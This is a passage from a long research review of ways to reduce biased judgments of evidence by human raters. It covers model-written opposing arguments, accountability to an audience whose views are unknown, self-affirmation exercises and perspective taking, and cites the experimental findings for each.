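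A rater could make the same mistake. If an interface requires her to list ten flaws in a study she likes and she can think of only four, she may conclude that the study is unusually solid. Asking for two or three would be safer. The reversal question largely avoids the problem because it doesn't require a list.

### Opposing arguments written by a language model

A language model can write the opposing case in seconds, so readers don't have to come up with it themselves or get discouraged when they run out of ideas. Most experiments on AI-written opposing cases have used questions with a known answer and measured over-reliance, which is how often people follow an AI system when it is wrong. Participants in these experiments are usually deferring to a machine, so their motive differs from that of people in the death-penalty experiment, who were defending a conviction.

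Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite the 1984 paper as the basis for their intervention. They gave each of 192 people four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question, discussed it with a language model, and answered again. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its answer was correct for three of the four questions. Before the discussion, half of them read one model-written argument for each of the two possible answers.

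Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. Their average movement towards its answer fell from 1.60 to 1.07 in log-odds, which means their odds on that answer were multiplied by about 3 instead of about 5. Accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without them, but the improvement was not reliable in the planned tests. The model alone scored 75 percent. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. But their stated probabilities were worse overall. Their average Brier score (the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better) was 0.376, compared with 0.329 without the arguments.

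In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with the help of ChatGPT. Some read a single explanation of why a claim was true or false, and others read a case for each side. Reading both sides improved judgments when the single explanation would have been wrong, but worsened them when it would have been right. It also did no better than showing people passages retrieved from sources. The retrieved passages are the relevant comparison for raters who already have the cited source, so an opposing case is useful to them only if it improves on careful reading.

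Two-sided arguments don't always make people's judgments less accurate. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), participants judged reviews using a model's predictions. Adding an explanation for the opposite prediction made them less likely to follow the model when it was wrong, without significantly reducing their overall accuracy. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), explanations that compared the AI's suggestion with another option did not reduce over-reliance. The researchers think this was because the alternative shown was even worse whenever the AI recommended a poor option. That agrees with Hirt and Markman's finding that an implausible alternative doesn't help.

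Making a plausible case for the wrong side can also be difficult for a model. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue in one explanation that a claim was true and in another that it was false, but it sometimes gave the same verdict in both. Participants used this as a clue to the right answer. Current models are far more capable than the ones in these experiments and probably argue for false conclusions more convincingly. Raters would then have fewer such clues, and a one-sided counterargument could mislead them more.

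In *Just the Facts* (2026), talking to an AI system substantially lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory, even if they said they had never seriously considered that they might be wrong. Belief fell by 8.4 points among people who strongly denied ever having considered this and by 16.7 points among those who strongly agreed that they had. The difference between those figures may be due to chance, because it was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

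Counterarguments can also change people's judgments when there is no error to correct. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used trolley problems, moral dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Counterarguments from a model led some participants to reverse their judgments, and reversals were more common among those who had been unsure or had found the dilemma hard. Raters are often similarly unsure how much a study's weaknesses matter. If a model argues against every study that a rater approves of, it may replace her bias with its own.

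One way to limit this is to match the opposing case to what the person thinks. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype in which one AI agent helps the user state her position and summarizes it for her to confirm, another constructs an opposing set of values from that summary, and a third argues from those values. A version for raters could start from the reasons a rater gave for her score and test whether she would accept the same reasons if the study had come out the other way. That would be closer to the 1984 instruction than a general rebuttal, because it would question her standard for judging evidence rather than the study's conclusion.

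No published experiment appears to have tested this with congenial and uncongenial studies and measured the bias index. A good test would use studies of different quality and compare the model's help with simply asking the reversal question, which is easy to add.

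## Accountability to an audience whose views are unknown

The reversal question identifies what to check but gives people no reason to check carefully. Accountability gives them one, because a rater who knows she will have to explain her score to someone else may look for the weak points in her judgment before that person finds them.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who did much of the research on this idea, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He recommends predecisional accountability to an unknown audience. People must learn before they judge that they will have to justify themselves, and they must not know what their audience thinks.

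### How people prepare for an audience

Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, compared the decision-maker to a politician who wants to keep the approval of the people he answers to. Tetlock also assumed that people avoid mental effort when they can. On these assumptions, how people prepare to justify their views depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

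When people know what the audience thinks, the easiest course is to adopt a position it will like, which Tetlock called the acceptability heuristic. When they don't know, and haven't yet made up their minds, no position is obviously safe, so they try to work out what various critics might object to. He called this preemptive self-criticism. People who have already committed themselves can't back down without looking weak, so they concentrate on finding reasons they were right, which is known as defensive bolstering.

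The death penalty supporter in the earlier example is about to give −3 to the study that found more murders in death-penalty states. If she expects to explain the score to another supporter, her objection about the ten pairs of states will be enough. If she expects to explain it to a stranger, she has to think about the second set of ten pairs before she enters a number, because the stranger might be an opponent, who would ask why that set doesn't answer her objection. But if she learns about the conversation only after entering the −3, she will probably spend the time before it collecting more objections.

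Someone who has to explain her rating of a study to an audience whose views she doesn't know might weigh both sides and also choose a score near zero because she guesses it will offend nobody. Both responses would lower the bias index, but only weighing both sides involves judging the study better.

### The experiments of 1983

Tetlock published two experiments in 1983 that support parts of this account. In one, people expected to justify their opinions to another person. Those who knew this person was liberal or conservative shifted their stated opinions towards that person's views, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who didn't know the person's views kept their opinions but thought about the issues in more complex ways, apparently because they anticipated counterarguments.

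The other experiment used the evidence from a murder trial. People judging such a case tend to show a primacy effect, meaning that early evidence influences them more than late evidence. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) reported in *Accountability* that participants who expected to justify their verdict remembered the evidence better and showed no primacy effect. The benefit appeared only if they learned of their accountability before they saw the evidence.

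The timing result weakens the objection that accountable people merely report more careful opinions than they hold. Participants who learned late that they were accountable had just as much reason to make a good impression, so if accountability affected only what people reported, it should have worked for them too. Accountability seems to have changed how people took in the evidence.

Tetlock's later experiments found that accountability reduces other errors too. Accountable people made more allowance for outside pressure on a writer when they inferred the writer's attitudes from an essay. They were also less overconfident and more accurate when they predicted how someone had answered a personality test. But none of these errors depends on wanting a particular answer. People may be more attached to an opinion about capital punishment, which can be part of their politics, than to an impression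 of a defendant they formed a few minutes earlier.

### Opinions before and after commitment

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested all three responses in one experiment with 325 participants and four political issues, including capital punishment. They told one group that its answers were anonymous. The other three groups expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. One of these groups knew nothing about the partner's views, one expected a liberal partner, and one expected a conservative partner.

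Half of each group wrote down their thoughts on the issues before stating their opinions, and the other half did so afterwards. Trained coders scored the thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who only calls capital punishment barbaric scores 1. A participant who thinks some crimes deserve death but worries about executing the innocent scores 3. Higher scores require the participant to explain how such considerations are related.

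| Expected partner | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinions first | Liberalism of opinions, thoughts first | Liberalism of opinions, opinions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those whose partner's views were unknown showed the most complex thinking. They scored about half a point above the anonymous group, a large effect (*d* of roughly 0.9, inferred from the test statistic). Their scores were still low in absolute terms. If every answer had scored either 1 or 3, the share recognising a second side would have been 28 percent in the anonymous group and a little over half in the unknown-views group.

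The same expectation had the opposite effect on people who gave their opinions first. Their thoughts were simpler than those of anonymous participants who had also done so. Everyone had learned about the conversation at the outset, so announcing it early didn't prevent defensive thinking once people had taken a position. The researchers saw only what people wrote after giving their opinions, so any careful thinking beforehand would have gone unrecorded. Still, the result is a reason to doubt justifications that raters write after entering a score.

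People who knew their partner's views shifted their own opinions towards them, but only if they wrote down their thoughts first. Opinions given to the two known audiences differed by 1.12 points on a seven-point scale. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to shift automatically, whether or not they had time to think. They concluded instead that participants had tried to imagine how the partner saw the issue and had absorbed some of that view. If so, a rater who knows what her employer thinks may come to agree sincerely, and asking her to think harder could move her further towards the employer's view.

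This experiment measured how people wrote about their opinions, and participants did not evaluate any studies. A person can acknowledge both sides of an issue and still rate evidence lower because she dislikes it.

The effect on complexity may also be less dependable than the 1989 figures suggest. Ploger's undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity* (2018), compared anonymous students with students who expected to explain their views to someone whose views they didn't know. The 185 participants wrote about abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Accountability did not detectably increase complexity (*p* = 0.324). A sample of that size, evenly divided, has more than an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in 1989. However, significantly more people dropped out of the accountable group, so the remaining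 students in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

### The conditions for a benefit

In 1999 Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they are accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be interested in accuracy, care more about how people reach a judgment than about what they conclude, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

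The evidence for what happens without these conditions is uneven, and is clearest for timing. In the murder-trial experiment, accountability had no effect when participants learned of it after seeing the evidence, and people who must defend an earlier decision may cling to it. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board. A rater who fears losing her contract over a past score is in a similar position.

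Knowing an audience's views can distort ratings as well as opinions. In *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on performance appraisal with 191 participants, raters who knew their supervisor's view of an employee shifted their ratings and became less accurate. The thesis also predicted that accountability would help raters who didn't know the supervisor's view, but the results did not support this. Hiding the audience's opinion may therefore remove a source of error without making raters more careful.

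People who answer to an audience that values something other than accuracy will give it what it values. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, give the example of forecasters whose audience rewards funny explanations. A more realistic case for raters is a reviewer who mainly wants them to agree with their colleagues, which gives them a reason to guess the majority opinion even if nobody has told them what it is.

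The audience's knowledge matters because people prepare for the objections they expect. Someone who has to satisfy a statistician will think about sample size, whereas a layperson may accept any reason that sounds technical. Accountability can also make people themselves more easily swayed by arguments that sound plausible but are wrong, according to research cited in Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*.

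An audience's legitimacy affects whether people accept its demand for an explanation. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants were more nervous than anonymous ones (4.30 against 3.11 out of 7), but they also reported having more fun. People who see no good reason for the questions may feel only the discomfort, and withdraw or give the answer least likely to cause trouble. The higher drop-out rate in Ploger's experiment is consistent with this, but the experiment did not vary the audience's legitimacy.

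### Using too much information

Even a suitable audience can make some judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. For example, people who hear that a student studies only three hours a week predict poor grades. If they also hear that he plays tennis a few times a month and describes himself as cheerful, they predict grades closer to average, although neither detail helps predict them.

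The researchers gave 160 undergraduates descriptions of this kind and asked them to predict either the student's grades or the chance that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Some descriptions contained only useful information, and others added irrelevant details, further useful information or information supporting the opposite prediction. In pretests, at least 80 percent of people had rated each irrelevant detail as useless for the prediction.

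Accountable participants were more affected by the irrelevant details than unaccountable ones. They also responded more strongly to additional useful information, which suggests that they weren't just being cautious by moving every prediction towards the middle. They tried to use all the information because they expected to have to explain themselves, but they didn't become better at telling which parts mattered.

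A rater could make the same mistake with a cited source. Suppose a page describing the death-penalty study also mentions the researchers' university, the number of references and a teaching award won by one of the researchers. A rater who expects questions may feel that she should take all of this into account, and her rating will then depend less on the ten pairs of states. This would make her less accurate, even if it lowered the bias index.

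### Answering for the method or for the result

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a judgment, while outcome accountability means having to answer for whether the judgment was right. A doctor is accountable for process if she must explain why she ordered each test, and for outcome if her hospital looks only at how many of her diagnoses were correct. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions favour process accountability, which researchers had several reasons to prefer. In laboratory experiments, outcome accountability made people more reluctant to abandon failing investments and reduced the complexity of their thinking.

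Tetlock and Mellers describe practical problems with outcome and process accountability in a chapter on intelligence analysts. It can be unfair to blame analysts for events that nobody could have foreseen, and people who answer for results may manipulate the measure. At H. J. Heinz, managers whose bonuses required earnings to rise every year shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. An analyst could similarly raise her accuracy score by predicting mostly easy things. Process accountability can become a ritual in which people learn to look rigorous and spend effort on impressing their superiors instead of on the problem.

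Chang and colleagues compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for process in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. After 90 minutes of training, 1,850 participants estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers told one group that only accuracy counted and another that only the quality of its forecasting process counted. A hybrid group was accountable for both equally.

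Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, forecasters outside the comparison rated how useful the participants' written reasons were. To persuade participants that this system was fair, the researchers pointed out that bad luck on a question could not lower a process score.

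The main measure was the Brier score of each group's averaged forecast, summed over a question's possible answers so that it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The difference between the outcome and process groups (*d* = 0.23) is roughly equivalent to always giving the correct one of two answers a probability of 63 percent instead of 59 percent.

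Among individual forecasters, the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. One explanation is that the outcome group learned more from its mistakes because it received accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group found out how each question turned out but didn't get its detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being accountable for results from the effect of seeing one's scores.

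In a separate comparison, the gap between outcome accountability (0.282) and no accountability (0.411) was bigger but harder to interpret. The paper describes the assignment of the unaccountable forecasters as random in one place and not random in another, and these forecasters also received no training or feedback. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did as well as trained ones, but feedback might.

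People who had to justify their thinking (process accountability) made slightly worse forecasts than people held accountable for outcomes, but their explanations helped others more. Readers changed their own forecasts after seeing 10.6 percent of the explanations from the process group and 8.2 percent of those from the outcome group. Each change improved accuracy by about the same amount, whichever group had written the explanation.

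Outcome accountability is difficult to apply to raters because it requires a result to check their judgments against. A developer can hold raters responsible for correctly judging whether a passage contains the claim that an answer attributes to it, and could also pay them for correct answers. But there is no answer key for the quality of a study, so the developer would need experts to supply a reference score, and raters would then be accountable for agreeing with the experts.

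### Accountability and the death-penalty studies

The experiments described so far don't test whether accountability reduces motivated evaluation of evidence. Participants in the murder-trial experiment had no political stake in the verdict, and those in the 1989 experiment on opinions, who did have a stake, had no evidence to judge. In *Attitude accessibility and motivation as determinants of biased processing*, Schuette and Fazio (1995) included both by asking participants to evaluate two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether capital punishment deters crime.

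The researchers first had participants state their attitude to the death penalty either once or repeatedly. Repetition makes an attitude come to mind more easily. They then told half of the participants that they would publicly compare their own evaluations with an expert panel's conclusions. Evaluations matched attitudes most closely among people who had stated their attitude repeatedly and expected no comparison. Expecting this comparison therefore reduced the bias in people whose attitudes came to mind most easily.

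This is encouraging, because people who rate answers about capital punishment probably have their own opinions in mind. But the procedure differs from the one Tetlock recommends. Participants expected a comparison with experts' conclusions, which is closer to outcome accountability than to explaining one's reasoning. They could also have protected themselves by giving ratings near the middle of the scale. The result is also an interaction of a kind that needs a large sample to estimate reliably.

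Accountability also has a limit under Schuette and Fazio's theory, in which people need both the motivation to correct for an attitude and the opportunity to do so, meaning enough time and mental capacity. A rater with two minutes for each answer may worry a lot about being wrong but have no time to reread the method.

A meta-analysis could show whether accountability reliably affects this kind of judgment, and how much the effect depends on the audience. In 2017, Chang and colleagues cited one that Chang, Vieider and Tetlock were preparing. Even a large average effect across all types of judgment would be weak evidence of an effect on ratings of congenial and uncongenial studies, unless the analysis separated these ratings from tasks such as predicting grades.

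### From the laboratory to a company

Accountability that succeeds in a laboratory experiment can also fail in the workplace. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) describes a test at a company where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees. In preregistered analyses, the researchers found no evidence that the intervention narrowed the gaps between evaluations of white and racial minority employees.

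The researchers doubt that the sample was too small or that the managers ignored the intervention. In their online experiment, similar wording did change people's decisions. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* therefore attributes the contrast to a difference between hypothetical decisions and decisions in a real organization.

An earlier company study had seemed more promising. *Accounting for the Gap* (Castilla, 2015) examined rewards for almost 9,000 employees before and after a large private company made its pay decisions more accountable and transparent. Before the change, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller rewards than US-born white men with the same evaluation scores in the same jobs. This gap shrank afterward. But the company introduced accountability and transparency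 together, so the study can't separate their effects, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

Both company studies concern bias about people, so neither shows whether accountability would change how someone judges a source. Accountability may also work less well on managers than on raters. Managers have usually known their employees for months and formed opinions of them, while a rater often sees a source for the first time. Tetlock would expect people who have already formed opinions to defend themselves.

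In other ways, raters resemble the managers more than participants in an online experiment. They repeat the task for weeks, so a warning that they may have to explain a score can become routine, especially if nobody ever asks. They also work for an organization whose preferences they can try to guess. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting with real advertising staff and found that accountability sometimes led people to emphasize information that was acceptable to those they answered to instead of the most accurate information. Even if a developer never mentions politics, its raters could think they know which conclusions it prefers. Accountability wording that reduces bias in a single online session would therefore still need to be tested with working raters, over enough time for them to learn what happens when someone asks for their reasons.

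## Self-affirmation before unwelcome evidence

Accountability can backfire when people already have a position to defend. Self-affirmation aims to make them less defensive. Before reading evidence against their position, participants spend a few minutes writing about something they value that is unrelated to the issue. The exercise doesn't mention bias or fairness, so it gives participants fewer clues about what the experimenter hopes to find than the reversal question does.

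### Evidence as a threat to identity

The psychologist Claude Steele set out self-affirmation theory in 1988. It assumes that people want to see themselves as good and capable, and that they base this self-image on many things, such as friendships, work, skills and politics. Someone whose self-image is threatened in one of these areas can therefore compensate by thinking about another.

*When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) applied self-affirmation theory to how people judge evidence. A belief can be part of an identity. For example, believing that the death penalty deters murder can be part of being a conservative. A study that contradicts the belief then threatens that identity, which the reader can protect by finding fault with the study. But if she has just been thinking about what a good friend she is, less of her self-worth depends on being right about deterrence,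 so she has less need to reject the study.

Other theories don't make this prediction. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people are uncomfortable holding conflicting beliefs, but being a good friend does nothing to resolve a conflict about the death penalty. Earlier research on self-esteem suggested that affirmation might make people more stubborn, because those with high self-esteem tended to resist persuasion more. Cohen and colleagues replied that high self-esteem may only make people surer of their opinions, whereas affirmation reminds them that their worth doesn't depend on the opinion in question.

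If self-affirmation theory is right, affirmation weakens the reader's motivation to reach a preferred conclusion. It doesn't teach her what to check in a study or give her a reason to check it carefully.

### The usual exercise

Participants first rank about eleven values and characteristics, such as creativity, athletics, sense of humour, and relations with friends and family, by personal importance. The researchers leave out anything likely to be connected with the issue, such as religion when the evidence is about capital punishment. Those in the affirmation group then explain in writing why their top-ranked value matters to them and describe a time when it was important. Those in the control group explain why a value they ranked low, often ninth, might matter to someone else.

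A neutral task for the control group is hard to find, because students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into an affirmation. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues instead asked the control group to list everything they had eaten and drunk in the previous 48 hours. The exercise usually takes 10 to 15 minutes.

### The experiments of 2000

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with students who held strong views. In the first, 47 proponents and 25 opponents of capital punishment each read a four-page invented report that contradicted their position. The two versions described identical methods but opposite findings. In one, for example, murder rates were higher in 12 of 14 states after they adopted the death penalty, and in the other they were lower.

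Affirmed students responded more favourably to the report (*d* of roughly 0.7, inferred from the test statistic). But this measure combined ratings of the researchers with the students' own views on capital punishment, so it doesn't isolate how they judged the evidence. Their general attitude to the death penalty moved about as far towards the report's position as the control group's did (1.74 points compared with 1.56 on a 13-point scale).

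The second experiment, with 80 students, replaced the writing with false praise. The experimenter told affirmed students that they had scored 22 out of 25 on a test of social perceptiveness and were in the top 5 percent. This time attitudes shifted more in the affirmed group, by 1.93 points compared with 1.25 on a seven-point scale. Affirmed students also found the report more convincing (4.70 compared with 4.13 out of 7), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance and came almost entirely from the women.

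The third experiment is the most relevant to rating because participants judged both sides. Sixty-four students with strong views on abortion read a debate between a pro-choice and a pro-life advocate, did the writing exercise, and then rated each advocate on qualities such as how reasonable, informed and biased they were. On nine-point scales, unaffirmed students rated the advocate on their own side 1.74 points higher than the opponent, while the gap among affirmed students was 1.00 point. This gap corresponds to the bias index, so affirmation reduced the bias by about 43 percent.

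Of the 0.74-point reduction, 0.41 came from lower ratings of the congenial advocate and 0.33 from higher ratings of the uncongenial one. Only the first change was statistically significant, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that affirmation had mainly made people more critical of their own side. The two changes are too similar in size to support that conclusion.

This result is promising but imprecise. The study had 64 participants, far fewer than the roughly 500 needed to detect a halving of an average-sized bias, so the true reduction is probably smaller than reported.

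The experiments also didn't vary the quality of the evidence. The researchers deliberately made the reports and both sides of the debate persuasive, so a more favourable response to the unwelcome side looked like an improvement. Affirmed readers might have responded just as favourably to a weak study. Sherman (2009), in *Affirmed Yet Unaware*, cites research in which affirmation led people to process information less deeply, which would make this more likely.

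### When people have their convictions in mind

Cohen, Sherman and colleagues proposed in *Bridging the Partisan Divide* (2007) that affirmation works only if people have the relevant identity in mind when they meet the evidence. Someone who isn't thinking of herself as a patriot has little need to protect that identity, so affirming her worth in another part of her life should make no difference.

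In the main experiment on evidence, 43 students who considered themselves patriotic filled in a questionnaire about either standing up for their values or trying to be rational. They then read an invented report arguing that American policy in the Middle East had helped create the conditions for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Afterward they rated how valid and convincing the report was, how informed and objective its author was, and whether its main claims were true. In two further experiments, all the participants were pro-choice. In one they negotiated with a live opponent over a bill to restrict abortion, and in the other they imagined such a negotiation.

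| Experiment and measure | Focus before the task | Affirmed | Threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on US policy (43 students): openness, 1 to 9 | Convictions | 6.40 | 5.22 |
| | Rationality | 5.70 | 5.96 |
| Live negotiation (35 students): concessions made | Own true beliefs | 7.43 | 3.94 |
| | None added | 4.45 | 5.56 |
| Imagined negotiation (39 students): restrictions accepted | Standing by beliefs | 10.23 | 8.05 |
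| | Compromise | 7.91 | 11.11 |

Affirmation made people more open when they were focused on their convictions, made no reliable difference when they were focused on rationality, and made them less willing to compromise when they were focused on compromise. Cohen and colleagues explain all three results by arguing that affirmation frees people from whichever identity they have in mind. Someone who is thinking of herself as cooperative therefore feels less need to cooperate. A rational person can either accept or reject a report, so thinking of oneself as rational creates no pressure for affirmation to relieve.

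The results also count against a suggestion Cohen and colleagues made in 2000, that affirmation might work by making the issue seem less important. In the 2007 experiment, affirmed students who were focused on their convictions considered the issue more important than threatened students did, and their thoughts about the report were more balanced.

However, students in the comparison group of these experiments wrote about a time when they had failed to live up to a value or had hurt someone, so the group was not a neutral baseline. In the experiment with the report, the two rationality groups averaged 5.83, almost exactly halfway between the affirmed and threatened students who were focused on their convictions. The difference between these affirmed and threatened students could therefore be because affirmation made them more open-minded, because threat made them less so, or both.

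It is also unclear whether the questionnaire made anyone's convictions more salient. Cohen and colleagues checked it on a separate group of 21 students. Those who answered the questions about rationality described themselves as more rational, but the questions about convictions had no detectable effect on how principled people said they were, perhaps because nearly everyone already rated themselves highly. The main experiment had only about eleven people in each combination of conditions, so it was also unlikely to estimate an interaction accurately.

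Affirmation had no effect when people were focused on rationality. This is the most troubling result for a developer that employs raters, because telling them to be objective may put them in that frame of mind. Asking them to think about their political convictions instead would be risky, since the readers least open to the report were those who were focused on their convictions and had not done the affirmation exercise.

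### Eleven experiments with little effect

*Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2021) reports 11 experiments that eight independent teams ran between 2008 and 2016. In March 2018 the lead researcher asked colleagues for unpublished studies of self-affirmation and politics, whatever their results, and included every one offered. Three teams published their results before the joint article appeared. Collecting studies this way reduces the bias caused by journals' preference for positive findings, but it doesn't show how many studies were never offered.

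The samples ranged from 130 to 3,799 people. The teams measured belief in conspiracy theories, hostility to the other party, views on climate change and immigration, and factual beliefs such as whether the number of jobs had risen. They put every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and tested whether affirmation weakened its link with partisanship or a related attitude. Across all the experiments, affirmation changed this link by an average of 0.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. Lyons and colleagues advise caution about this average because it combines different outcomes, but the separate results also show no consistent benefit.

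In one experiment, 455 people judged the credibility of a news message that called climate change either a hoax or real, a task close to what raters do. According to the figures Lyons and colleagues give for each message, affirmation raised Republicans' ratings relative to other participants' by 0.01 in both cases. This slightly widened the partisan gap for the hoax message and slightly narrowed it for the message that called climate change real.

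The bias index averages the two, which gives a change of zero with a margin of error of about 0.04. On this scale, the reduction in the abortion debate of 2000 would be about 0.09. The comparison is rough, because the students in 2000 held unusually strong views and may have had more bias to remove. But if affirmation generally had that large an effect on judgments of credibility, this experiment should have shown some sign of it.

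The 11 experiments applied affirmation to new outcomes. None closely repeated the experiments of 2000 or 2007, so they don't show that the original findings were false. In five of them, participants did the exercise and then reported their attitudes without reading any new evidence, so those five are a poor test of whether affirmation changes how people judge evidence. But the collection does undermine the broader hope that a short writing exercise will make people less partisan in surveys and online tasks.

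It also makes the earlier successes look less reliable. Lyons and colleagues list 13 previous political experiments, with samples of 35 to 509 people. Most found that affirmation worked only for certain people or in certain circumstances, which varied by study. In one, affirmation made people with pro-environmental views more constructive about the environment and people with the opposite views less so. Few researchers have checked whether a given condition makes the same difference in a second study.

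### Accepting discomfort without accepting the facts

Recent Danish research tested a related idea, that people reject unwelcome facts to avoid feeling bad. *New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Filip Kiil of the Copenhagen Business School surveyed more than 4,100 voters about immigration in three studies, published in *Politics and the Life Sciences*. In the first, participants were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a claim that suited their politics than one that didn't. People who were better at accepting unpleasant feelings showed no less of this bias.

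In the second study, half the participants listened to a recording that taught them to notice unpleasant sensations without resisting them. All participants then read true statements, attributed to the country's official statistics agency, that contradicted their views on immigration. The recording made people more accepting of their feelings but no more likely to believe the statements. In the third study, people who habitually rethink stressful situations to feel better showed slightly less partisan bias, although Kiil had predicted from theory that they would show more.

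Kiil's Danish studies weaken the common assumption that people would accept unwelcome facts if the facts were less upsetting. But the studies didn't include self-affirmation, and they measured whether people believed a fact, not how they rated a study's methods, and the two may respond differently. According to self-affirmation theory, people also don't need to feel better for affirmation to work. In the abortion experiment, affirmation had no reliable effect on mood, and students in a better mood were not detectably less biased.

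### Whether the right conditions explain the failures

Defenders of the theory can reply that affirmation works only when it is well timed, the person feels threatened, and the relevant identity is salient. Sherman notes that affirmation's negative effects have appeared under conditions the theory specifies. If the 11 experiments lacked the necessary conditions, their results would not be surprising.

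This reply is least convincing on timing. In 2000, affirmation seemed to work both before people read a report and after they read a debate. Cohen and colleagues suggested that it can reduce defensiveness either while people read or when they think back on what they read. That is plausible, but it means the theory makes few firm predictions about when the exercise should work.

The argument about salience has a different problem, which is that the experiments of 2000 succeeded without any reminder of political identity. In 2007, Cohen and colleagues suggested that this was because committed partisans usually have that identity in mind when they meet a message about their cause. If so, the partisans in the later experiments should have had it in mind too, at least those who read political information. Lyons and colleagues also cite research in which merely mentioning political parties made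 people's partisan identity salient.

Defenders have a better case when they point to threat, especially for the five experiments that presented no evidence. But Lyons and colleagues argue that the earlier political studies didn't vary the threat to identity either, so their successes don't show that threat is what matters. *Threatened by science* (2026), in *Public Understanding of Science*, directly examines the role of threat in people's rejection of scientific evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, and whether affirmations within science communication can reduce that threat.

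Researchers rarely check whether the exercise made participants feel affirmed, because asking could itself affirm them. When an experiment fails, defenders of the theory can therefore blame the exercise. One solution is to run the check on a separate group, as Cohen and colleagues did for their questionnaire.

The details of the exercise may matter too. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists record their plans for experiments, describes a trial of 16 versions. They vary in whether participants write privately or expect others to read their answers, whether they write about one thing or several, whether they write about values or past experiences, and whether they learn the purpose of the exercise. As of 5 December 2025, the entry contained no results. The plan was for 3,200 people, including 800 in control groups, with another 600 in comparison conditions such as higher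 pay.

With 1,200 people on each side of each of the four comparisons, the trial could detect small differences (*d* of about 0.11). But the outcome is performance on a paid task that requires effort, so even a clearly better version of the exercise would need testing on judgments of evidence. The comparison of private and shared writing is relevant to raters, who might write less freely about their values if their employer could read the answers.

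The defenders' reply is testable if they say in advance when affirmation should work. Researchers could randomly assign partisans to affirmation or a neutral task, and to a reminder of their convictions or a focus on rationality, then have everyone rate studies of varying quality that support or contradict their views. If affirmation halves the bias after the reminder and does nothing otherwise, detecting that difference would take four times as many people as detecting the halving alone. That is about 2,000 people on the earlier assumptions, compared with 43 in the 2007 experiment with the report.

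## Perspective taking

In perspective taking, people deliberately imagine how someone else, usually an opponent, views the matter. Unlike self-affirmation, it targets how people see others rather than themselves. Researchers use the name for at least three tasks. A supporter of the death penalty could imagine how an opponent feels about executions, write the best argument against the death penalty, or predict how an opponent would rate the study of ten pairs of neighbouring states.

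Each task could change her own rating of that study in a different way. Imagining an opponent's feelings could make her dislike opponents less, and so make her less eager to see them proved wrong. Writing their argument could make her less sure of her own conclusion, so a study that contradicts it would look less suspicious. Predicting an opponent's rating could draw her attention to parts of the method she had overlooked.

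Only the prediction task is about evidence. It resembles the reversal question, except that the person imagines someone else judging the same result, rather than imagining how she would judge a different one.

### Imagining how opponents feel

The best evidence on this task comes from the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a contest to find ways of reducing political hostility in the United States. Researchers and activists submitted 252 ideas, and the organisers tested 25 of them in one online experiment with 32,059 Democrats and Republicans (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*). The treatments' effects are directly comparable because each was measured against the same control group with the same questions.

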